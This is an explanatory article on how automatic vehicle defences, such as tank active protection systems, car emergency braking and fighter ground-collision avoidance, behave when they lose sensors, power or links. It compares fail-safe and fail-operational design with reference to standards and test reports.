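# When a vehicle's automatic defence loses its sensors or its connection

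## How an automatic vehicle defence works and what it can lose

An automatic vehicle defence is an onboard system that detects an incoming threat and intercepts or avoids it with little or no human action. Some warships carry radar-directed guns that fire on anti-ship missiles. Many cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Tanks and other armoured vehicles can carry an active protection system, which detects an incoming projectile and destroys or misleads it.

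The Soviet Union developed Drozd, the first active protection system to enter service, between 1977 and 1982. According to Feickert's 2016 briefing for the US Congress, *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts*, Drozd had a primitive radar on each side of the turret and protected only the forward 60 degrees, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect another direction. The market leader today is Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael. It entered Israeli service around 2010 (sources give dates from 2009 to 2011) and was first used in combat in 2011, according to Army Technology's *Ukraine war active protection systems*.

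Such defences work by interception or by evasion. Interception stops the threat before it arrives, usually by firing something at it, and military writers call this "hard kill". Evasion means moving away from the threat, hiding from it or misleading it, and its military forms are mostly called "soft kill". For example, JED's *APS More Critical Than Ever for Protecting Armor Against Drones* (2026) describes an upgrade of the S-KAPS system that assesses a threat and then lays a corridor of smoke, opaque at several wavelengths, so that the vehicle can avoid the threat. Automatic braking is also evasion, because it changes the car's motion rather than acting on the obstacle. An interceptor has to meet a fast projectile in a very small volume at the right instant. Smoke needs less precise aim, but Feickert notes that soft-kill measures have to match the particular threat, and those that mislead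 guidance systems don't work against unguided rockets.

### The steps of a defence

Either kind of defence works in six steps. It detects an object, tracks it, identifies it, decides whether to respond, acts, and checks the result.

Sensors detect the danger. Trophy has four radar antennas around the turret, which together cover every horizontal direction, according to Lappin's *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. Iron Fist, an Israeli rival that the US Army is adding to some of its Bradley infantry vehicles, pairs small radars with infrared cameras, as TWZ's *Iron Fist Active Protection System For Armor Can Shoot Down Drones* explains. A car typically uses a front radar, a camera behind the windscreen, or both.

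To track an object, the computer compares successive measurements, works out the object's speed and direction, and predicts its path. Most active protection systems then try to intercept anything they predict will enter a zone around the vehicle. The system also has to identify the object while tracking it. An active protection system has to distinguish a rocket from a bullet or a bird, and an emergency brake has to distinguish a pedestrian from a steel plate in the road. Warships and aircraft also have identification friend or foe (IFF), in which friendly aircraft identify themselves by replying to a radio signal.

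The computer responds if the object is of a type the defence can counter and is on a path to the vehicle. It calculates where the response will meet the object, then releases it. An emergency brake compares the time left before the collision with a threshold and checks whether the driver is already braking or steering.

Trophy then swings one of its two launchers towards the threat and fires a plate of explosively formed penetrators, which are metal slugs shaped and thrown by an explosive charge. It also alerts the crew, and a mechanical arm loads the next plate. Army Technology says the kill zone is narrow, to lower the risk to friendly soldiers nearby. The slugs should destroy the warhead or set it off early, but fragments may still reach the tank. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, noted in its fiscal year 2019 review that the Army counts on the armour of its Abrams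 tank to absorb them. Finally, the sensors check whether the threat has stopped and whether another is behind it.

| Step | Sensor | Data link | Power | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Essential | Only for warnings from outside the vehicle | Essential | Not needed |
| Track | Essential | Only for outside tracks | Essential | Not needed |
| Identify | Essential | For IFF and outside reports | Essential | Helps where time allows |
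| Decide | Uses the existing track | Only if several vehicles divide the targets | Essential | Releases the system beforehand; may override |
| Act | Needed for aiming | Only if the interceptor takes guidance in flight | Essential, along with interceptors or brakes | Not needed |
| Check | Essential | For reporting to others | Essential | Reads the warning, arranges resupply |

Power appears in every row. The link matters little to a tank or a car, whose defence runs entirely on board, but much more to a ship that relies on other ships and aircraft for early warning. People are involved mainly before the sequence starts and after it ends.

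### Trophy's extension to drones

Rafael designed Trophy against guided missiles and shoulder-fired rockets, most of which fly on fairly flat paths. TWZ's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* recounts that the company was open about the limits of the system's overhead cover. Those limits drew public attention in October 2023, when Hamas used small drones to drop munitions on Israeli Merkava tanks. Israeli units put metal screens over the tanks' turrets. A year later Rafael announced an upgrade against drones and missiles that dive from above, but declined to say how it worked or when it was first installed on a vehicle. Forecast International's *New Counter-Drone Capability and New Markets Raise Profile of Advanced Vehicle Protection* (2025) reports a further announcement in January 2025, which listed commercial drones, one-way attack drones and larger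 fixed-wing aircraft as targets.

At the Eurosatory exhibition in Paris in 2026, the European joint venture that sells Trophy showed two versions of the system, which differ mainly in their radar. Prus reports in *EuroTrophy presents Trophy active protection system configuration with drone defence features* that the classic version keeps its S-band radar, while the alternative uses the X band, which has shorter wavelengths. The company says the X-band version is better at tracking many slow targets. The tank on show also carried eight interceptor drones in two launcher blocks. Trophy's fire control chooses a response by the type of target, using its own launchers against rockets and an interceptor drone against an aerial threat. It can also pass target data to the tank's remotely controlled weapon station, which is possibly a third response.

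Identification therefore matters more in the new version than in the old one. The system can recognise a rocket by its speed, but a small drone moves at about the pace of a bird and may hover. A wrong identification now also causes the system to select the wrong weapon.

The systems crews have differ from those shown at exhibitions. In November 2026 German soldiers in Lithuania cut steel mesh with grinders and bolted it above the turret of a Leopard 2A7A1 that already had Trophy. Militarnyi's *Improvised Cage Armor Installed on a German Leopard 2 Tank* (2026) describes the mesh as protection against small diving drones, which Trophy was not originally designed to counter. Iron Fist's maker released footage in January 2026 of the system knocking down drones in tests, but TWZ could not determine from it how far the protection extends overhead. Assessing a particular vehicle's defence therefore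 starts with identifying which version of the system it carries.

### How much time there is

The time available is the distance to the threat divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks:

t = d / v

An anti-tank rocket that averages 250 m/s covers 200 m in 200 / 250 = 0.8 seconds, and the defence must complete all six steps in that time. Feickert reproduces an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a common type of rocket-propelled grenade only if the shooter is at least 30 to 100 m away, depending on the rocket's speed. Those figures imply speeds of 100 to about 330 m/s, so a rocket fired from 200 m would arrive in 0.6 to 2 seconds. At 250 m/s, the rocket travels 75 m of the 200 m during a 300-millisecond reaction.

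A sea-skimming missile, which flies a few metres above the water, allows more time. If it is launched from 40 km away and flies at 300 m/s, just under the speed of sound, it arrives in 40,000 / 300, or about 133 seconds. The ship's own radar cannot see the missile for all of that time, because the curve of the Earth hides it at first. With the radar 20 m above the sea and the missile at 5 m, the usual approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km, which the missile covers in 92 seconds. An aircraft that sees the launch and reports it over a data link gives the ship the other 41 seconds of warning. Doubling the missile's speed halves all these times.

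A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 m each second, so it reaches an obstacle 30 m ahead in 30 / 13.9 = 2.2 seconds. On a dry road, decelerating at 8 m/s², it needs v² / 2a = 13.9² / 16, or about 12 m, to stop. That leaves 18 m, or 1.3 seconds, to detect the obstacle and apply the brakes. On a wet road, decelerating at 5 m/s², it needs 19 m to stop, which leaves just under 0.8 seconds, about as long as the tank has.

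In all three cases, the working time is the distance at which the sensors first detect the threat minus the distance at which the response must have taken effect, with the result divided by the closing speed. A fault that shortens the detection distance reduces this time even if every later step works perfectly.

### Six ways to lose a defence

When an automatic defence loses a sensor or its connection, it may fail to respond, respond late, respond wrongly (by firing at a harmless object, braking unnecessarily or aiming at the wrong place), or hand over to a person. Which of these happens depends on what it has lost.

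Sometimes a sensor provides no signal because mud covers the camera, a fragment has broken an antenna, or the threat comes from a direction that no sensor covers. The vehicle then makes no response on that side unless another sensor's coverage overlaps, and it responds late if that sensor detects the threat only at closer range. Trophy's four antennas face different ways, so losing one would presumably leave a gap in one sector and normal cover elsewhere. This is a degraded mode, in which a system keeps operating after a fault with reduced performance or coverage. A missing signal is at least fairly easy to notice, and the system can then warn the crew and hand that sector over to them.

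False data are harder to deal with. Ground features and man-made objects return stray echoes, known as clutter, and Feickert lists the consequences as shorter detection range, late or missed detections, and false targets. A sensor can also drift out of alignment and report a real rocket in the wrong place. The US Army tested for this in late 2018. A platoon of tanks with Trophy manoeuvred and fired their guns, and testers then shot four inert rocket-propelled grenades to assess whether the system had kept its calibration. DOT&E was still evaluating the results when it published its review. False data typically lead to a wrong response, or to none if the error moves the predicted path outside the protected zone. Handover is unlikely because this is often a silent fault, which neither the system nor its operators detect.

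The third case is a lost link, in which a vehicle loses its data connection to the people or systems that inform or direct it. A car still brakes as well as before. A tank keeps its own defence but loses warnings from neighbouring vehicles, and two tanks may fire at the same rocket. How vehicles side by side should divide incoming threats was largely an open question when Feickert wrote in 2016. The ship in the example above responds up to 41 seconds later. If the IFF exchange fails, a friendly aircraft may stay unidentified, and shooting at it would be the wrong response. If the vehicle has no crew, the defence also loses the person it could have handed control to. Interceptor drones may also depend on a link, if they need guidance from the tank after launch.

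A power or computing failure can stop the whole defence at once. European Security & Defence's *Countering the Drone Threat to Heavy Armour* (2026) points out that the vehicle's electrical system feeds both the active protection system and the jammers, so losing it disables interception and part of evasion. Failures can also be partial. In the first phase of US testing, Iron Fist intercepted threats inconsistently, which DOT&E attributed largely to dud interceptors and power failures at the launcher, both problems in the action step. The older Bradley A3 could not generate enough power to run the system, and the Army was developing new power components for the A4. An overloaded or restarting computer responds late. A handover works only if the warning display still has power.

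Unlike emergency brakes, a defence that fires interceptors can run out of ammunition. Trophy reloads itself from a limited supply, and each Iron Fist launcher holds two rounds. Russia is working to raise the number of interceptors in its Arena-M system from 12 to 36, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Working to Increase Number of Interceptor Munitions in Arena-M*. A system responds late during a reload and cannot intercept once its supply is gone. Its sensors can still detect and track a threat, so the crew can get a warning and a direction, and can still use smoke or move the vehicle.

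Finally, someone may have switched the defence off. An interceptor that explodes near the vehicle endangers people outside it, and Feickert expected that US crews might have to turn the system off when soldiers on foot or civilians are close. The defence can also be put on standby, where it has power but will not act until someone or something releases it. It then does not respond to a threat, or responds late if the crew reacts in time. Sometimes the equipment is not on the vehicle at all. Prus reports that the US Army plans to treat Trophy on its newest Abrams tanks as wartime equipment and does not normally mount it in daily service. An outside observer can easily confuse an inactive defence with a gap in coverage. After the drone attacks of October 2023, TWZ could not say whether the Trophy systems on the Merkavas had been running.

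The options left to a human after handover also depend on the vehicle. A driver whose automatic emergency braking has failed can still press the brake pedal, but a tank crew has no manual way to hit a rocket that is half a second away and can only take cover, move or lay smoke.

### Where machine learning comes in

These systems use machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples, mainly at the identification step. *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of UAVs* (2024) divides the radar methods for classifying drones into those that use AI, commonly neural networks, and those that do not. Even with a trained classifier, accuracy depends on how finely the radar resolves range and angle and on how well it rejects clutter.

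Makers' claims for 2025 and 2026 go further. According to Egozi's *AI Supercharges Rafael's TROPHY Active Protection System*, Rafael has added AI to Trophy's detection, classification and interception. NextGen Defense reported that the South Korean company Hanwha presented a system in 2026 that uses AI software to assess a threat's speed, trajectory and type. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Company I-SEE Working on Anti-Drone Active Protection System* reports that the Ukrainian firm I-SEE has a tracker that estimates a drone's distance, calculates how far ahead to aim and fires a net without operator input, but that the automated turret for a full vehicle system is still in development. These claims all rest on the companies' own statements, and companies can use "AI" to describe what is largely ordinary signal processing.

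Makers seldom publish the rule that triggers the response, but the rules they do describe are usually simple. For example, the system responds if a threat's predicted path enters the protected zone, using a launcher against a rocket and an interceptor drone against a drone. Most emergency brakes work in a similar way. A neural network recognises the pedestrian in the camera image, and a fixed threshold on time to collision triggers the brakes. In other products, it is less clear whether the rule is fixed. BAE Systems' *Vehicle Protection Systems* advertises countermeasures that depend on threat confidence, range and required effect, and either a fixed table or a trained model could make that choice. A fixed rule does not protect against a mistaken label, because it relies on that label. If the network classes a drone as a bird, a correctly working rule will not trigger a response.

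Designers disagree about what a defence should do when it loses something it relies on. Some favour fail-safe design, in which the defence stops acting after a fault and warns the crew that it has stopped. Others favour fail-operational design, in which it keeps defending with whatever sensors, power and interceptors still work. Others want human control, in which the defence reports what it has lost and a person decides whether to act.

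## The case for switching off and warning the crew

Supporters of fail-safe design argue that a wrong response creates a new danger, whereas a missed threat leaves people in one that already existed. The new danger often affects people who were safe, such as the driver behind a car that brakes for a shadow, or a soldier beside a tank that fires at a bird. After a sensor fault, the defence may be unable to tell real threats from false ones, so they conclude that it should not act at all.

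For most vehicles real threats are also rare, so a faulty defence is much more likely to act when it shouldn't than when it should. Suppose a car is on the road for 300 hours a year and needs emergency braking once in ten years. If a damaged radar detects a phantom obstacle every 100 hours, the car brakes needlessly three times a year, or about 30 times for every real emergency. These figures are illustrative, but needless braking would be much more common than necessary braking over a wide range of values.

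Truck drivers have reported failures of this kind. In May 2023 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into false automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks. The investigation is still open. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports 18 complaints and says some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after a false activation and nearly hit the median. These reports illustrate the danger of a needless stop in a vehicle that can weigh 80,000 pounds, but 18 complaints don't give a failure rate, and the magazine belongs to an association of owner-drivers that argues the technology is not ready.

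Warning the crew matters as much as switching the system off. A driver who thinks the automatic brake still works may follow the car in front more closely, and a tank commander who thinks his vehicle's defence still works may cross open ground that he would otherwise avoid.

### What the standards mean by a safe state

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with dangers from malfunctioning control systems. Its general international standard, IEC 61508, defines a safe state as a state of the "equipment under control" in which there is no unacceptable risk. This equipment is the machine, such as a press or a boiler, not the computer that runs it. ISO 26262, which adapts the standard to road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode that, after a failure, carries no unreasonable level of risk. Neither definition equates "safe" with "off". The first edition of ISO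 26262, from 2011, listed a switched-off mode as one example of a safe state, alongside normal and degraded operation.

ISO 26262 does not define "fail-safe", and engineers define it in different ways. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) reviews the definitions in use. Most describe a fail-safe system as one that moves to a defined state when it fails, and one group of researchers adds that it generally stops providing its function in that state. Most apply the term to the failed system itself, while others apply it to the vehicle and its occupants. Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing, likewise treats a safe state as a condition of the controlled object rather than of the computer. A brake computer that has shut down is harmless in itself, but the car's safety then depends on who is driving it.

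ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. If automatic emergency braking switches off, the driver is already steering and watching the road, and the brake pedal still works, so the car is about as safe as one that never had the system. If the system brakes hard unnecessarily on a motorway, the driver behind may be unable to avoid a crash. Developers therefore usually set stricter requirements for preventing unwanted braking than for guaranteeing wanted braking, and switching the system off meets the stricter requirement.

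This reasoning fails once the driver is no longer driving. Stolte and colleagues note that the safety case for a highly automated vehicle cannot rely on a driver as the fallback. China's new mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, therefore requires more than a warning. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a car whose user fails to take over must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings an automated vehicle that cannot continue to a stable, lower-risk stop. The car should aim to stop at the roadside, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

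### From self-test to restart

Switching off safely takes several steps, which can be illustrated with mud on a car's front radar. The first step is a self-test. When the car starts, the system checks its memory, power supply and connection to each sensor, and it repeats some of these checks during the drive. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), an early EU rule on emergency braking, defines a "self-check" as a function that looks for failures semi-continuously while the system is active. Mud doesn't break any electrical connection, so the system has to infer it, for instance when the radar receives no echoes but the camera shows traffic ahead. If the checks miss the problem, it remains a silent fault and none of the later steps happen.

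The system then has to decide that the odd readings amount to a fault. One bad reading may be noise, and a system that shut down for each one would hardly ever be on. Waiting for more readings takes time, however, and ISO 26262 sets a limit on that time. Its "fault tolerant time interval" is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Detection and reaction together have to fit inside it:

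t(detect) + t(react) < t(fault tolerant)

Suppose a fault makes the controller brake at 6 m/s² when the road is clear. If the self-test runs every 50 milliseconds, requires three bad results in a row and takes another 50 milliseconds to release the brakes, the braking lasts 0.2 seconds. The car loses 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 m/s, or about 4 km/h, and the driver behind can probably cope. If the self-test requires 20 bad results, the braking lasts 1.05 seconds and the car loses 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

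Next the system inhibits its output, meaning it blocks the command to the brakes or the launcher. Engineers call a component that does this "fail-silent". The name is confusing because such a component can still report its fault, whereas a "silent fault" is one that goes unreported. In a common design, a separate monitor continuously sends a permission signal to the brakes or launcher. If the monitor or its wiring fails, the signal stops and the automatic command is blocked. A late block still helps with brakes, because the car can release them, but the system must block an interceptor before launch.

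The fourth step is the warning, usually a light or message on the instrument panel. The driver needs to know what no longer works, and ideally why, because some causes, such as mud on a sensor, are easy for the driver to fix, while a computer fault is not. The system also logs the fault, with the time, the sensor and the operating mode. A mechanic can use the log to look for an intermittent fault that has disappeared by the time the car reaches the workshop. After an accident, investigators can use it to establish whether the defence was working, had failed or was off.

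The last step is switching on again, and the conditions should depend on the fault. Once the driver has wiped the radar clean and the readings have stayed normal for a while, the system can reasonably resume by itself. A computer that has failed its memory test should stay off. Some writers reviewed by Stolte and colleagues hold that a fail-safe system must remain in its safe state until something further happens, such as an external reset. Similarly, under the Chinese standard, a car that has made a minimal risk manoeuvre can use automated driving again only after the powertrain is restarted. An overly strict rule would cause problems, since many cars stop and restart their engines at every red light. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2021), a 2021 proposal for UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking on cars and vans, clarified that drivers do not have to reactivate the braking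 system after an automatic engine restart. The proposal also separated the notice that a system is still starting up from the notice that it has failed.

### What the rules on emergency braking require

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 and amended that November. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires a car to detect malfunctions in its emergency braking, including lower performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor. The car must turn on a dashboard warning light if a malfunction takes the system below the standard's minimum performance, or if the system has reduced its own performance below that level.

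The standard therefore requires the warning but leaves the manufacturer some choice about the shutdown. A car with a dirty radar could brake using only its camera, at lower speeds, as long as the warning light is on. This only partly supports the fail-safe view.

The standard also bans any manual control whose sole purpose is to switch off emergency braking, though it permits automatic deactivation in certain situations. Carmakers petitioned for an off switch, and NHTSA refused. It also refused their request for clearer terms and a test procedure for the malfunction light, because it considered the requirement adequate as written.

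None of this binds carmakers yet. The 2024 rule set a deadline of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The industry's main association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* records that the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadlines to 2031 and 2032. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models found that cars still struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also establish procedures to verify that a system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver, much as the carmakers had requested. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on false braking. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline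 stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although some news reports treated the extension as settled.

UN Regulation 152 applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries that have adopted it. In the copy credited to UNECE, the UN commission that administers it, the introduction includes the principle that a system failure must not endanger the safe operation of the vehicle. Regulation 131, the equivalent for heavy vehicles, contains the same sentence, and the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds that the system must take no action in normal driving. Regulation 152 requires a steady yellow warning light when a failure, such as a blinded or misaligned sensor, prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

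Unlike the US standard, the UN regulation allows an off switch. The driver must take at least two deliberate actions to use it, a light shows that the system is off, and braking assistance returns at the next engine start. In some cars, drivers can bypass the two actions because switching off stability control, which helps to prevent skids, automatically deactivates emergency braking too. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal to require two deliberate actions in these cases as well, under the older versions of the regulation. The responsible UN working party also sent a supplement to the newest version to a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

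### A ranking that puts doing no harm first

The US Air Force has published a ranking of priorities for its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter and flies it away from the ground when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery* that the system predicts the aircraft's path from its altitude and satellite-navigation position, then compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is close, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then hands back control.

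Three requirements govern when it may act, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in a dangerous situation.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, uses weapons, manoeuvres in combat or flies in close formation, and act only when a collision requires it.
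3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to avoid the ground.

The engineering paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks recovering the aircraft, the system's purpose, last, below preventing nuisance warnings. One likely reason is that pilots switch off equipment that keeps interrupting them, and then it can't save anyone. The ranking also suggests that after a fault the system should inhibit the automatic climb and warn the pilot. If the satellite-derived position is wrong, the system may compare the aircraft's path with the wrong hill, and a sudden climb in close formation could cause a collision.

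The system's record is good evidence that designers can put doing no harm first, keep unwanted actions very rare, and still save lives. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure, in a programme that ended in 2010. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes it as still expanding on the F-16. The record is much weaker evidence about faults, because in most of these cases the pilot failed while the system was working. The ground is also only an occasional threat to an F-16 pilot, and nobody is deliberately creating that threat.

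### Switching off on purpose

Even when every sensor works, the crew sometimes has good reason to stop the defence from acting, because its interceptors can endanger people nearby. This is a particular problem for infantry fighting vehicles such as the Bradley, whose soldiers get in and out under threat. A single off switch would protect those soldiers from the interceptors but leave the whole vehicle exposed to attack.

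In September 2022, the Army held an event at Aberdeen Test Center where soldiers could try Iron Fist on the Bradley and comment on it. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* reports that senior non-commissioned officers suggested letting the Bradley's commander put individual protection zones in standby while soldiers load and unload. They also suggested that the system alert the crew to near misses so that the crew can target the threat. These were the soldiers' opinions, not measured results. DOT&E observed the event but did not assess Iron Fist there. It then recommended that the Army consider building the suggestions into the production version.

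Standby by zone limits the loss of protection to the side where people are standing, but a commander under fire may forget to reactivate the rear zone before driving off. The UN braking regulation reduces a similar risk by restoring the system at the next engine start. A Bradley could have a comparable rule, such as reactivating the zone when the ramp closes, although this would be dangerous if a soldier were still outside.

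The near-miss alert warns the crew without firing at the rocket. A rocket on course to miss does not need to be intercepted, but the crew would still want to know that someone is shooting at them and from where. The alert would remain useful with the launchers inhibited, provided that the radar still worked.

### When off is not safe

Critics of fail-safe design object that an armoured vehicle under fire is not in a safe state with its defence off. The standards partly support them. IEC 61508 applies the term "safe state" to the equipment under control, which here is the tank and not its computer, and a note to the definition says that some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled. Stolte and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. By that test, switching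 off with a warning may be safe on a training ground but unsafe in an ambush.

The calculation based on rare threats also reverses in battle. If a crew expects several rockets an hour and the faulty radar produces one phantom in that time, most of the responses will be to real threats. Enemy fire is a likely cause of sensor damage, so a defence that shuts down after every fault would tend to do so when the crew needs it most. Critics can also cite the 1987 missile attack on USS Stark and the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. In both cases, an automatic defence was in standby or disabled.

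How much protection a vehicle loses when its defence is off depends on what else protects it. In the 2022 tests, DOT&E found the Abrams tank's armour adequate against debris from an interception. The Bradley has lighter armour, and DOT&E concluded that it would need a more efficient intercept than Trophy's to keep the remains of a threat from penetrating the hull. If debris from an intercepted rocket can endanger a Bradley, a rocket that isn't intercepted is much more dangerous.

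Defenders of fail-safe design reply that the crew still has options. They can reverse behind a building, lay smoke, return fire, or let a vehicle with a working defence go first. This argument is good if the warning arrives before the attack, because even a minute is enough to move into cover. It is weak once a rocket is in the air, because 0.8 seconds is too short even to read a warning. It fails for a tank with a broken track, and for an uncrewed vehicle that has lost its link and has nobody to warn.

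A designer can partly answer the objection by switching off as little as possible. If one radar is damaged, the launcher on the other side can stay on. The crew could also keep smoke available when the launchers are switched off, because smoke released by mistake does far less harm than an interceptor fired by mistake. Smoke does not stop an unguided rocket, though, so the tank would have only its armour against one on the damaged side.

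## The case for defending with what still works

Supporters of fail-operational design want the defence to reorganise its working parts and keep running, even if it then protects the vehicle less well. This goes further than shutting down only the defence on the tank's damaged side.

The argument for defending with what still works is strongest when the threat keeps coming and nobody can take over, because switching off the defence is then itself a failure. A tank crew cannot stop a rocket already in the air, and a driverless car heading for a stalled lorry has no driver to brake.

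Even stopping an automated car can be dangerous. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) warns against simply stopping in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel after a critical error. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that slowing down reduces risk only if surrounding traffic can adapt to a slow or stationary vehicle. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an emergency manoeuvre may itself cause a collision when other road users break the rules.

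### What the terms mean

The taxonomy by Stolte and colleagues sorts systems by asking whether there is a fault, whether the system can stay in a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and whether it performs as well as a fault-free system should. A system without a fault is simply "operational". The other answers give four categories:

| Category | Safe state? | Function | Example |
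|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues at normal performance or better | Electric steering with two motors, each strong enough alone |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues below normal performance | An engine in "limp home" mode, which lets the car drive on slowly |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Stops | An automated car that abandons its trip and parks safely |
| Fail-unsafe | No | May stop or continue | An automated car that loses its steering at speed and has no backup |

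The steering example shows how the categories combine. If one motor develops a fault and switches itself off, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required force, and fail-degraded if the other motor supplies less, but enough to drive safely. Similarly, a tank's broken radar may have to switch off so that the rest of the defence can keep working.

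Each label applies only to a particular combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues note that a single combination nobody planned for is enough to invalidate a label given to the whole system, and that car engineers regularly assume that faults occur one at a time. That assumption is doubtful for a tank, because one explosion can damage a radar and a launcher together.

Engineers also use these terms differently. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues reviewed reserve "fail-operational" for full performance, while others require only a core function or a minimal level of service. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes pulling over to the shoulder as fail-degraded because the car is still driving under restrictions, but the taxonomy classes it as fail-safe because the car does not finish its trip. The broad sense of "fail-operational", which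 includes degraded operation, is more useful for vehicle defences because few vehicles have room for a complete spare set of radars and launchers.

### From fault to reduced operation

To keep working after a fault, a defence has to detect the fault, isolate the faulty part, reconfigure the rest and then operate within reduced limits. Isolation matters because the computer combines data from several sensors, so false positions from a radar with a bent antenna can spoil tracks that would have been accurate using the undamaged radars alone. The computer therefore has to discard the damaged radar's data before it reassigns the remaining sensors and launchers.

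*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for the AI that interprets a car's surroundings. When a monitor detects a scene containing objects unlike those in the AI's training data, the car switches to a perception program that doesn't use AI.

Reconfiguring also takes time. If a backup computer needs two seconds to start, a rocket launched from 200 m away will arrive first. Törngren and colleagues therefore keep the backup's analysis and planning running all the time, so it can take over as soon as the main system fails.

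For a car, engineers can calculate the reduced limits from how far the remaining sensors can see. The car must be able to stop within that distance:

d = v × t + v² / 2a

Here d is the detection distance, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a wet-road deceleration of 5 m/s², a car that detects obstacles at 150 m can drive at up to about 130 km/h. If a fault cuts the detection distance to 40 m, the limit falls to about 64 km/h. A tank cannot slow the rocket down, so its limits have to restrict which threats the defence engages, or where the crew takes the vehicle.

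### Three ways to arrange a backup

The most obvious arrangement is to duplicate the whole channel, from sensor to command, so that if one fails, the other carries on at full performance. Purdue University's course slides *using simplicity to control complexity* describe more redundancy in the Boeing 777, whose flight controls have three parallel channels, each with three different processors. The software also includes a sophisticated new controller and an older one based on the 747's.

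Törngren and colleagues doubt that duplication is enough for automated driving. Two copies of a complicated system are as hard to prove safe as one, and both may fail from the same cause. If designers make the two systems different to avoid this, something has to decide which is right when they disagree. A third system allows a vote, but *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* warns that voting schemes introduce failures of their own. Copying is especially weak against errors in machine learning because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, design faults can affect all the copies. If a neural network mistakes a drone for a bird, an identical network given the same image will make the same mistake.

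The Simplex architecture replaces the second copy with a simpler controller. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers verify the simple controller thoroughly. They then have to prove only that it could still recover from the result of any command the high-performance controller gives, not that every such command is correct.

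Suppose a complex controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake at 6 m/s². Braking takes 20² / 12, or about 33 m. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 8 m before it starts to slow. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller before the gap shrinks to about 41 m. Beyond that distance, the complex controller can stay in control, provided it doesn't speed up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as limiting the complex controller's authority rather than verifying the controller.

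Simplex then depends on judging correctly when recovery is still possible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the constraint on the switching rule. A sensor fault can make that judgement wrong. If the radar reports 60 m when the gap is 35 m, the monitor will switch too late. Simplex also suits braking better than interception, because a car can usually stop, while a tank facing an incoming rocket has no comparable safe state to return to. A designer could still pair an AI classifier with a simple rule based on speed and predicted path, but Törngren and colleagues caution that simpler, more defensive perception may cause false alarms.

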